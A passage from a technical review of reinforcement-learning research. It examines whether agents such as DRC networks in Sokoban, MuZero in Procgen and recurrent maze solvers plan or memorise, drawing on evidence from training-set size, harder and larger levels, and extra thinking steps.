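The agents memorised 1,000 random mazes almost perfectly and still scored more than half the maximum on 10,000. A larger convolutional network raised the score on 10,000 to 1.6. A perfect training score is therefore very weak evidence of what an agent has learned. With ordinary rewards, agents scored 2.1 in training whether they trained on 10 levels or 10,000, but their scores on new levels ranged from below zero to perfect.

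A Sokoban agent would have to store more for each level, since it needs a sequence of about thirty moves instead of a list of good and bad objects. Even so, DRC(1,1) could plausibly have memorised the 3,350 levels that its gap implies.

Memorisation is also easy to produce by accident. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a single hand-made level of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The agents scored about 7 out of 8 on that level, but did worse than a player making random moves on three of the four other hand-made levels.

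### Why more levels can improve training scores

The Sokoban agents trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than those trained on more. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a smaller training set is usually easier to fit.

Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent that learns from reward has to find a solution by chance before it can reinforce or memorise it, so repeated attempts at a level it never solves leave it with nothing to memorise. A larger set has more easy levels, and what the agent learns from them helps it solve harder ones.

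Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in Procgen. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Beyond a certain number of levels, training scores in many games rose as the set grew. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to an implicit curriculum, in which the range of difficulty across levels works like a series of graded exercises, even though nobody designed it as one.

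Suppose one level in twenty is easy enough for a beginner to solve by luck. A set of 100 levels has five of these, and the agent may memorise their solutions, which won't help it solve other levels. A set of 10,000 has 500, and learning a general skill is more efficient than memorising 500 separate solutions. The agent can then use that skill to solve slightly harder levels, learn from those, and so on.

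The generalisation gap is misleading when an agent trains on few levels, because if it cannot solve those levels, its score cannot fall much on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues note that some of their gaps were small only because training and test scores were both poor. The results for agents trained on 1,000 Sokoban levels need the same caution, and those for 10,000 levels are more informative.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the attempt. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

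The figure of 10,000 levels does not apply to other games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap even with 20,000 training levels in random mazes up to 25 squares wide, where the agent saw only the 9×9 patch around it and so also had to remember where it had been. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) report in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* that about 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple tasks with rooms, doors and keys. However, their MiniGrid agents also learned by imitation and received rewards for exploring, unlike the Procgen agents used for comparison. How many levels an agent needs depends on how varied the levels are, what the agent can see and how it trains, so a count is meaningful only when compared with another agent's count in the same game.

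Results from Procgen also weaken the case that the Sokoban sweep is evidence of planning. Cobbe and colleagues compared convolutional networks of three widths and found that larger networks generalised better after training on 500 levels. The widest had about sixteen times as many parameters as the narrowest. They designed the games mainly to test visual recognition and quick, low-level responses, so a larger network can overfit less even in games that need little planning. The Sokoban result is nevertheless more striking in one respect, because DRC(3,3) gained so much with only a few more parameters.

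### Speed of learning

The Sokoban networks' scores differ more early in training than at the end. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of held-out levels, while the plain CNN solved 25%, I2A 21%, the ResNet 14%, VIN 12%, the LSTM 5% and ATreeC 1%. After a billion steps, the ResNet was three percentage points behind DRC(3,3).

The early score is also good evidence against memorisation. The agent would have to average 22 steps per attempt to try all 900,000 training levels once in 20 million steps, and half of those levels take at least 30 moves to solve. DRC(3,3) had therefore attempted the average training level less than once when it reached 80%, so it had hardly any opportunity to learn particular levels by repetition.

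It is much less clear whether fast learning is also evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues ran a simpler test in which the agent had to cross a 32×32 grid to a goal without stepping on any of 12 to 24 square obstacles. Each attempt used a new map.

| Network | Solved after 1 million steps | Solved after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| Plain CNN | 3% | 90% |

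VIN had little left to learn because its route-finding was built in. It also used the player's position directly, and it had only about 20,000 parameters, compared with more than 4 million for the DRC. The DRC had to develop its own way of finding routes, which took longer, but it ended up slightly more accurate.

In Sokoban, which does not suit that calculation, VIN learned more slowly than the plain CNN. How fast a network learns thus depends on how well its built-in structure suits the game, whether or not that structure is a planning procedure.

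Small changes in a network's wiring affect how fast it learns. When Guez and colleagues removed the whole-board summary from DRC(3,3), it learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final score. On medium levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but overtook it, solving 94% after a billion steps compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). The ranking of these two networks depends on how long they train, so early learning speed is not a reliable measure of planning.

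Step counts also leave out how much computation each step takes. A program with a built-in search, for example, may simulate dozens of futures before each move. Step efficiency measures practice in the game, which is the right measure when practice is hard to get, as it is for a robot. An agent that learns in fewer steps may still use as much computation as one that needs more, or even more computation.

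### Agents with a built-in planner

If planning reduces the number of levels an agent needs, agents designed to plan should need fewer than similar agents without a planner. Zhao (2025) tested this in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by comparing a planning agent called Skipper with a model-free agent that had the same base architecture. Both had to reach a goal on 12×12 grids without stepping in lava. Skipper generates a set of intermediate positions, estimates the distances between them and chooses a route.

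Zhao trained Skipper and the model-free agent on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 fixed levels, or on a new level at every attempt, with 20 training runs in each condition. The test levels were new and had between 25% and 55% lava, compared with 40% in training. After training on 50 levels, the model-free agent did well on those levels and badly on new ones, which Zhao takes as a likely sign of memorisation. Skipper did much better on new levels. The model-free agent did similarly well only when it trained on a new level at every attempt.

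The argument for planners predicts this pattern, but Skipper would have some advantage on new layouts even without a planner, because it bases its distance estimates and moves on a few local patches of the grid. Skipper also needs some variety in its training levels. When trained on a single level, it did poorly even on that level, probably because it learns to imagine positions by separating what changes within a level from what stays fixed.

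In the same experiments, having a planner did not guarantee good performance. Director, another agent that sets itself intermediate goals, did well when trained on one level, but its performance fell quickly as the number of training levels grew.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tried to separate planning from the other benefits of a model. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each Procgen game and compared it with an agent that had the same network and method of reusing past experience, but no model or search. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), MuZero averaged 0.50 on unseen levels and the other agent averaged 0.36.

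They then trained the model-free agent to predict rewards and values five steps ahead, without using the predictions to choose moves. Its score rose to 0.45. So nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage came from learning a model, which seems to give the network a better internal description of the game. Planning with the model added at most 0.05. Also training MuZero to predict its own future internal state raised its score to 0.64, a larger gain than planning had produced.

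The same experiments show that step efficiency can easily mislead as a sign of planning. MuZero slightly outscored the best earlier agents after training for 30 million frames, while those agents had trained for 200 million. But the comparison agent, which did not plan, also trained for 30 million frames and matched Prioritized Level Replay, one of the specialised model-free methods trained for 200 million. Much of the reduction in training frames must therefore come from something other than planning, such as the reuse of past experience.

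Anand and colleagues also varied the number of levels, using 10, 100, 500 or an unlimited supply. The extra prediction training made almost no difference with 10 levels but a large difference with 100 or more. The same method can therefore look useless or valuable depending on how many levels are used.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues found that search helped less on new levels. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small game based on *Pac-Man* and tested it on others. Searching with the learned model improved its scores only slightly. They then let it search with a perfect simulator of the game, to rule out errors in the learned rules. This helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

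This is because MuZero uses learned judgements to choose which moves to explore and to rate the resulting positions, as its search does not play every line to the end. These judgements had not carried over to new mazes, so a planner with perfect knowledge of the rules can still need many levels. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the judgements do carry over, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

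They also found that search contributes mainly during training. Across eight tasks, including Sokoban, a version that searched in training but not in testing achieved a median of 90% of full MuZero's performance, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search in testing achieved 47%. An agent can therefore perform well because it planned during training, even if it does no planning when tested.

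More recent work has not settled how much planning itself reduces the number of training levels an agent needs. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports scores 17% to 48% above the best model-free agent on unseen levels of seven Procgen games. Its agent practises in episodes generated by a learned model, and a curriculum picks the most useful ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the curriculum, and the agent practises in these episodes before the test rather than using them to choose moves during it.

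*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained to plan from prepared examples. In BlocksWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks, it had no failures with 100 training examples for each puzzle size and only a few with 30. With five, it failed on most of the larger puzzles. It needed more examples in the pancake puzzle, where each move reverses part of a stack, because it also had to learn how reversal works. It learned from few examples, but the numbers are not comparable with those for Sokoban because an agent trained by reward has to find its own solutions.

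### Other reasons for learning from less

Exploration can determine whether an agent learns a task before planning matters. Andres and colleagues had agents copy a few recorded solutions to MiniGrid levels before training them by reward. As few as two recordings could make the difference between learning the task perfectly and not learning it at all. An agent that appears to need more levels may therefore only need to succeed for the first time.

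Guez and colleagues dealt with this problem by training DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) to copy an expert's moves, so neither network had to discover solutions. On small training sets the two made similar numbers of errors, but DRC(3,3) still predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. Luck in exploration therefore cannot fully explain its smaller gap.

The order and difficulty of levels can matter as much as their number. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on a version of *Frogger* with a new level at every attempt. Agents trained at full difficulty won no test levels after 40 million steps. When the difficulty started low and rose with each win, agents won 57% of new levels at full difficulty. But in a game about digging for gems under falling rocks, the difficulty stalled at a fifth of the maximum, and the agents did worse on hard levels than agents trained on hard levels throughout.

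In the mazes with ordinary rewards, architecture clearly affected how many training levels an agent needed. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, neither with a built-in planner. Both scored a perfect 2.1 on 1,000 training levels, but on new levels the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. The fully connected networks needed 10,000 training levels to reach 1.9 on new levels. A convolutional network treats an object the same way wherever it appears, as the game requires, and this alone reduced the number of training levels needed by about nine-tenths.

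Tuning can be just as important. Cobbe and colleagues found that Rainbow, a standard learning algorithm, learned almost nothing in Procgen with its default settings but improved greatly after they spread its training over eight parallel workers. Andres and colleagues turned failure into success in one MiniGrid task by raising the time limit from 240 to 480 steps.

The DRC may have had a tuning advantage in Sokoban, because Guez and colleagues chose its settings there. In the other games they kept those settings and changed only the encoder, but they picked the best of several ResNets for each game. The DRC still solved about 80% of Boxworld levels after 200 million steps, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet and under 10% for a network the game's inventors designed to reason about relations between objects. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the DRC's learning speed.

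## Making the puzzles larger and harder than in training

Strong agents score close to the maximum on held-out levels that resemble their training levels. Harder levels spread the scores out, and levels larger than any in training show how large a puzzle an agent can still solve. In a difficulty sweep, researchers raise one measure of difficulty in steps and record the share of levels solved at each step. Solving levels beyond the range seen in training is called extrapolation.

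Levels outside the training range rule out stored solutions more firmly than ordinary held-out levels do, because a level with seven boxes is not a near-copy of any level with four. Solving them is weaker evidence of planning, since a rule of thumb about the few squares around a box works on a board of any size. The interpretation of results across a range of difficulties also depends on how difficulty is defined.

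### Measures of difficulty

The number of boxes and the size of the grid are the easiest things to set. Going from four boxes to seven on an open 8×8 floor raises the number of possible positions from about 38 million to about 35 billion. But the number of positions doesn't reflect how the boxes interfere with each other. For example, a large room in which every box stands next to its own target is easy with any number of boxes.

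The length of the shortest solution reflects the layout, but finding it requires a solver. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* picks the position with the lowest total of moves made so far plus estimated moves still needed, and generates every position one move away from it. For the estimate, they added up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Solving one Boxoban level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes. A long solution can still be easy to find, for example when a box has to go down a winding corridor with no branches.

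Another measure is the number of nodes A* expands, or positions it picks, before it finds a solution. This reflects how many plausible alternatives a level offers, but it also depends on how accurate the estimate is. In the corridor level with the tempting first push, each box starts one square from a target, so the estimate is 2, but the solution takes 17 moves. A solver that recognised blocked corridors would expand fewer nodes on that level.

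These two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Taufeeque and colleagues compared both with the number of thinking steps (time steps in which the network computes but nothing moves) that DRC(3,3) needed to solve a level. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer shortest solutions on average. The number of A* nodes was only weakly related to thinking steps, so difficulty for A* evidently differs somewhat from difficulty for the DRC.

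Researchers can also define a hard level as one that a particular player fails. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) did this for chess puzzles in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, using ratings based on how often people on the website Lichess solved them. They trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on higher-rated ones. They caution that the ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs, since puzzles that people find difficult may not take more steps to solve.

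### How Guez and colleagues chose the medium and hard levels

Guez and colleagues used trained agents to judge which levels were difficult enough for the medium and hard parts of Boxoban. For the medium part, they used the DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased before every move. They generated new levels in the usual way, let this agent try each one ten times and kept those it never solved. For the hard part, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then let this agent try each level in a separate batch of medium levels ten times and kept the first 3,332 it never solved.

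If the agent draws its moves at random from the probabilities it computes, its ten attempts at a level will differ. A level that it solves half the time has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after all ten, while one that it solves 5% of the time has a 60% chance. The filter therefore keeps mostly levels that the agent almost never solves. The DRC(1,1) solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, so at most 5% could pass, and finding the 500,000 medium levels must have required at least ten million candidates.

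The medium filter is useful for testing planning because it removes levels that a network can solve with one round of updates per move and no memory, so a larger share of the remaining levels should require looking ahead. But the filter keeps any level the network did badly on, whatever the reason. A level may remain because it needs a long plan or because the network's rules of thumb misjudge an odd arrangement of walls.

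Using one agent's failures to select the hard levels also makes some comparisons unfair. That agent, a DRC(3,3), would score close to zero on them, however good it was on other levels. Another DRC(3,3) with similar training probably shares some of its weaknesses, and a network of a different design may share fewer, so a comparison of designs on the hard levels is likely to be biased against the DRC.

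"Hard" also means hard for an agent that stopped training at 85%. With up to two billion steps of training, the best agents of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of the hard levels. A tree search guided by the move probabilities of the weaker DRC(1,1) solved 94%. The search took ten hours, or about 11 seconds per level, while a DRC(9,1) took less than 48 minutes to reach 80%. The weaker network combined with search can therefore solve most of the levels that the stronger network fails to solve.

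One might expect a planner to outperform other networks on the medium levels. After two billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) scored 17 points higher than their ResNet on these levels, but it also scored slightly higher on the unfiltered levels. Comparing networks with equal scores on the unfiltered levels is fairer, and their results from different stages of training make this possible.

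| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC(3,3) | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |

In the first pair, the ResNet is slightly ahead on medium levels. In the second, the DRC leads by 7 points, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Between its two rows, the DRC gained 2.5 points on unfiltered levels and 18.7 on medium ones, so one point on the first scale is worth about seven on the second. The unfiltered scores come from 1,000 levels and have a margin of error of about one point. Taufeeque and colleagues, who plotted many such stages, also conclude that the two designs do similarly well on harder levels when they do similarly well on easier ones. (DRC(1,1) did somewhat worse than this pattern predicts.)

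The medium levels thus seem mainly to magnify differences that are hard to see on the unfiltered levels, where scores are close to the maximum. They don't reveal an ability that the DRC has and the ResNet lacks.

### From four boxes to seven

The medium and hard levels have four boxes on a 10×10 grid, as in training. To test extrapolation, Guez and colleagues gave the trained networks levels with up to seven boxes on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percentage points and still solved more than 90% of the levels. DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points and fell below 80%. I2A, the agent with a learned simulator, had a reported loss of 34 points in the same setup.

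To judge these losses, suppose each box added an independent risk of failure. An agent that solves 99% of levels with four boxes would then solve 0.99^(7/4), or 98.3%, with seven, a loss of 0.7 points. An agent that starts at 90%, the score reported for the original I2A, would lose about 7 points. The actual losses are about five times as large in both cases. The extra boxes evidently get in each other's way, and the difficulty this causes grows faster than the number of boxes.

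The DRC(3,3) result is further evidence against memorising whole levels, but it is weaker evidence of planning. A rule about a box in a dead end applies to the seventh box as well as to the first. Levels with seven boxes also have seven targets, so the nearest target tends to be closer. DRC(1,1), which can do very little planning within a move, still solved most of the levels.

The difference between the two DRC networks could arise because the larger one planned further ahead, or because it had rules that covered more of the board. I2A shows that an agent with a planner can still fail to extrapolate. This may be because it learned its simulator from boards with four boxes, and simulator errors on more crowded boards would make its plans unreliable.

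### Larger boards and the output layer

A DRC trained on 10×10 levels cannot play a 13×17 level, however it solves puzzles, because one of its layers has a fixed input size. Its memory modules apply the same small filters at every square, so they can run on a board of any size. But the fully connected layer after them takes exactly 3,200 numbers, 32 for each of 100 squares, and a 13×17 board produces 7,072.

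Taufeeque and colleagues removed this obstacle by replacing the output layer. They found that four channels in the last memory module correspond to the four possible next moves, and fitted a simple readout, or probe, for each move that gives a prediction at every square. To turn these predictions into one decision, they combined the average over the board, the maximum and the share of squares where the probe predicted the move. They fitted the weights of this combination on 3,000 Boxoban levels to match the original layer's choices, and left the memory modules unchanged. The new output matched the old one on 77.9% of moves in medium levels.

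They then tested the altered network on a public collection of levels made mostly for human players, giving it at most 1,000 steps. It solved 64 of the 484 levels with both sides longer than 10 squares, 38 of the 203 with one side longer than 10, and 221 of the 486 within the original limits. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training level, and some had three to four times as many boxes.

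The success rate falls from 45% within the original limits to 13% on the largest levels. This drop should not be attributed to size alone, because the levels also come from different sources. The collection contains 23 sets, and the network's scores vary widely between them.

| Set of levels | Levels solved, all sizes | Levels solved with both sides over 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick (made for children) | 87% of 61 | none in the set |
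| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 85% of 60 | 74% of 19 |
| Simple sokoban | 56% of 61 | 47% of 51 |
| Microcosmos | 5% of 40 | none in the set |
| Nabokosmos | 0% of 40 | none in the set |
| Sokoban | 0% of 50 | 0% of 48 |

The design of a level can matter far more than its size. The network solved 14 of the 19 large levels in Sokoban Jr. 1 but none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, where no level has both sides longer than 10. Taufeeque and colleagues say they also struggled with the sets on which the network scored zero.

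These scores probably understate what the memory modules can do, because the new output layer is only a rough copy of the old one. Running both layers on the smaller levels, with extra walls to fill the grid, would show how much the replacement lowers the scores. Even so, the experiment shows that the network had learned something that works on larger boards, which could not be seen with its original output layer.

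To find the network's limit, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the player pushes boxes from left to right through a series of vertical lanes. There is only one route, so difficulty depends almost entirely on its length. The network solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 upwards, even with extra thinking steps. On these larger boards it pushed the boxes through some lanes but never found the rest of the route.

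This weakness is less basic than it looks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), traced it to a signal that fades with distance. The network builds a route square by square, and on a 40×40 board the signal marking the route died out after 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets are never very far apart on the small training boards, so the network didn't need to carry the signal further during training.

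They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, with no further training. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of a level that involves a wrong turning, having previously managed only the 20×20 version. On still larger boards the signal faded again, and stronger multiplication made the network unreliable. With a factor of 1.4, its route on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that helps on a 40×40 level, while the appendix gives 1.2.)

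A 20% change in signal strength cannot have given the network a new method, so it must already have had one that could handle longer routes. It failed at 16×16 because its settings were tuned to small boards. Without the follow-up, readers would naturally have concluded that the network had learned only tricks for 10×10 levels.

### Mazes: success in size, failure in shape

Networks that solve mazes have succeeded on puzzles much further beyond their training sizes. The task is simpler than Sokoban in several ways. The network sees a picture of a maze and marks every square on the route from start to finish, all at once. It learns from mazes paired with their solutions, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Unlike in Sokoban, no move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

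Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. Some networks were feed-forward. Others were recurrent, applying the same block of four layers repeatedly, so they could run for more rounds in the test than in training. At a depth of 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 30% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward networks solved 23%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when given five extra rounds in the test.

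These networks performed worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent this. They supplied the picture of the maze again at every round, so that the network always had the original problem available. They also trained it to improve on its own partial solutions after a random number of rounds, so that it could not learn steps that work only at a particular round. After training on 9×9 mazes, the new network solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and, with 2,000 rounds, 74% of 201×201 mazes. Without the repeated picture, it could not solve the 59×59 mazes.

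No Sokoban agent has come close to extrapolating this far, and Bansal and colleagues describe the result as learning an algorithm. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim by changing the mazes in other ways. Besides being the same size, the training mazes all started at a dead end and had no loops, so only one route led to the finish.

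With 3,000 rounds of computation, the network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 when the mazes were of the same kind as in training. But when the start could have several exits, it solved only 72% of mazes at the original 9×9 size. A second network, trained to settle into a stable final state, dropped from 100% to 94%. The accuracy of both networks fell steeply when the researchers opened some walls at random to create loops. More rounds of computation did not fix either problem.

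On mazes with loops, the first network's errors resemble those of dead-end filling, which suggests that it was doing something similar. Dead-end filling is a simple method that blocks every open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and finish, and repeats this until nothing changes. The method needs three passes to fill a side passage three squares long, starting from the closed end. In a maze without loops, only the route from start to finish is left.

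Each pass of dead-end filling needs to look only at a square and its neighbours, which suits a network that applies small filters. Larger mazes with longer dead ends need more passes. In a loop, every square has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never blocks any of them and the loop stays in the answer however long the method runs. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

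The network's behaviour does not completely match dead-end filling, which works even when the start has several exits. The network often failed in those cases, so Knutson and colleagues say only that it approximately learned the method.

Dead-end filling removes squares by a local rule until a route is left. This algorithm works at any size in mazes without loops, but it never forms a route and checks where it leads, so it would hardly count as planning under Bush and colleagues' conditions. Even perfect extrapolation to boards with a hundred times the area can therefore come from repeating a local rule.

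A test that varied only puzzle size would have found no weaknesses in this network. They appeared only when the researchers changed something that had been constant in training, and they appeared at the smallest size. Varying one measure of difficulty shows how far a method generalises along that measure, but researchers need to vary several to find out which training conditions the method depends on.

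Training on more varied mazes helped only partly. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on data that included even a few mazes with loops, the networks did much better on such mazes overall. But as the share of mazes with loops in training grew, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their errors no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

### Later tests of size

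Some later studies separate kinds of size that earlier tests had mixed together, such as the length of the route and the size of the maze. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained on 39×39 mazes to output routes of up to 100 steps. For longer routes, the researchers let it continue from where it had stopped. It was almost perfect on routes of any length in 39×39 mazes, although it only ever had to find up to 100 steps at a time. Its accuracy declined in 99×99 mazes, probably because start and finish were further apart.

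*Metriplector* (2026) reports another failure on larger boards that came from scale. A network trained on 250 loop-free mazes of 15×15 squares marked the route perfectly at that size. On 39×39 mazes, also loop-free, one version scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked squares that are correct with the share of the true route that is marked. A version with the same number of parameters and a correction for grid size scored between 0.95 and 0.99. The score gives credit for partly correct routes, so it isn't comparable with the share of mazes solved.

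A network can also fail on a larger puzzle only because the input contains something new. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers receive a maze as a list of numbered squares and their neighbours. A larger grid would contain numbers absent from training, so the researchers kept the grid at 8×8 and varied how many of its 64 squares belonged to the maze.

Recurrent networks do not always extrapolate. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained to play a war game on a 5×5 map, using a method like that of Bansal and colleagues. The networks extrapolated poorly to maps of up to 12×12. The researchers suggest that the nature of the game or too little training may be the cause. A game with an opponent is also less suited to this approach than a maze, because a larger map changes both how far the pieces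 have to travel and which strategies are good.

### How small errors add up

Even an agent whose method works at every size will usually solve fewer levels as they get longer. Suppose it has a chance e of making a fatal error at each move, and that the errors are independent. It then solves a level of L moves with probability

(1 − e)^L.

With a 1% chance of error per move, it solves 74% of levels that take 30 moves and 37% of those that take 100.

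| Chance of a fatal error per move | 10 moves | 30 moves | 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | under 1% |

The agent in the middle row is equally competent at every solution length. A falling curve therefore does not show that an agent's method breaks down on harder levels, and the agent may still be planning. The same caution applies to language models, which also solve fewer puzzles as the solutions get longer.

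The network of Bansal and colleagues had near-perfect scores on small mazes but failed 26 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares. This failure rate overstates the decline, because each picture had 166,464 pixels and a single wrong pixel counted as a failure. Twenty of the failed mazes had exactly one wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. In total, at most 62 of more than 16 million pixels were wrong.

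A wrong step in Sokoban only wastes time, and usually only a bad push can make a level unsolvable, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every error is fatal. The corridor level takes 17 moves, but only four are pushes. The length that matters for estimating success is therefore closer to the number of decisions that cannot be undone. With the replacement output layer, the network agreed with the original's choice 77.9% of the time. If every disagreement were fatal, its success rate over 30 moves would be 0.06%, yet it solved 45% of the levels within the original size limits.

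The formula shows how much of a decline length alone could explain. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and 76.6% of medium ones. If a typical unfiltered level takes 30 moves, the first score implies a fatal error about once in 4,300 moves. At that rate, the score would fall to 76.6% only if medium levels took more than 1,100 moves each, but the time limit was 120 moves. The network must therefore make more fatal errors per move on medium levels, so these levels are harder in some way besides length.

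The zig-zag levels depart from the formula in a different way: the network solved every level up to one size and none beyond it. Accumulating errors would have produced scattered failures that became more common with size, because a 16×16 level is only slightly longer than a 15×15 one. The sharp cutoff suggests a fixed limit on distance, and the fading signal turned out to be such a limit.

A gradual decline in success as levels get longer is little evidence of whether an agent plans, because an agent that follows rules of thumb and misapplies them once in a hundred moves produces the same curve as a planner that miscalculates equally often. To tell them apart, researchers would need levels of equal length that differ in how far ahead the player has to look. For example, one set might contain corridors where the nearest target is a trap, and the other might contain equally long corridors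 where it is safe.

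## Giving the agent more time to think before it moves

Researchers can also keep the levels the same and change how much the network computes before its first move. More computation on the same board helps an agent that is still working out a plan, but not one that recalls a stored answer or picks a good move in a single pass. Guez and colleagues therefore counted the use of extra time among their signs of planning.

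Extra time may also help a network with a memory, because recalling something can take several rounds of computation. Testing on held-out levels largely rules out this explanation, since the network has no stored answers for them. The test then distinguishes a fixed reaction to the position from a computation that is still running when the agent has to move.

### Thinking steps and what they gain

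To give an agent k thinking steps, the researcher replaces its first k moves with a move that does nothing. The network receives the same picture each time, but its memory keeps changing. The agent then plays as usual. The network doesn't learn during the test, so any difference between its score and its score at k = 0 comes from the extra computation. In DRC(3,3), each thinking step adds nine module updates.

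Guez and colleagues trained five DRC networks on unfiltered levels, then gave each up to ten thinking steps on the same 5,000 medium levels. With the extra time, the networks solved about 5 percentage points more of the levels. A plain LSTM, which does not keep the layout of the board in its memory, did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same gain in their own DRC(3,3), where six thinking steps raised the score on medium levels by 4.7 points. The score dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. They also compared the results level by level.

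| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.9% |
| Solved only without them | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward after thinking | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward after thinking | 5.3% |
| Failed both times | 16.5% |

With the delay, the agent gained three levels for every one it lost. The first two rows would be about equal if the delay only changed the course of play at random. Given the six steps, the agent solved 29% of the levels it otherwise failed, which is a more impressive figure than 4.7 points.

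In many of the rescued levels, the agent moved a box too soon when it had no thinking steps. It put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and six steps of thinking prevented this. In one example, the agent first pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked the way for a third box while pushing a second to its target. After thinking, it began with the second box, which left room for the others.

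Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions, but they are not consistently harder for A*. This makes sense if the network works on the whole board at once. A* examines one position at a time, so its work grows with the number of plausible wrong turns. A network that extends several routes in parallel might need time mainly in proportion to their length. Taufeeque and colleagues later found filters that extend routes this way, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

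Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in performance between eight thinking steps and none. Most of this benefit emerged within the first 70 million steps of training. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones.

They suggest that the network learned better rules of thumb for when to think on medium levels, so it needed forced steps less. A simpler possibility is that there were fewer failures left to rescue, since the share of medium levels the agent failed fell from 52% to 23% between 100 million and 2 billion training steps. Dividing the gain by the share of failures at each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

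### Longer corridors need more time

Averages over thousands of generated levels mix many kinds of difficulty. Bush and colleagues used hand-made levels that clearly required looking ahead. Their 200 "Cutoff" levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations each, follow the pattern of the corridor level described earlier, where the nearest target is a trap.

The DRC(3,3) agent solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels but none of these 200 levels. Given a few thinking steps before moving, it solved the vast majority of them. Standing still was one of its available moves, so it could have waited on its own, but it had not learned to do so here.

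A related set of levels had corridors of different lengths. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, one step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. (The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the set has no corridors of that length.) Each extra thinking step therefore let the agent handle corridors about four squares longer.

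### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in their version of the game, and circling leaves the board unchanged. They proposed that training still rewards the habit because it gives the network time to compute before a push it cannot undo.

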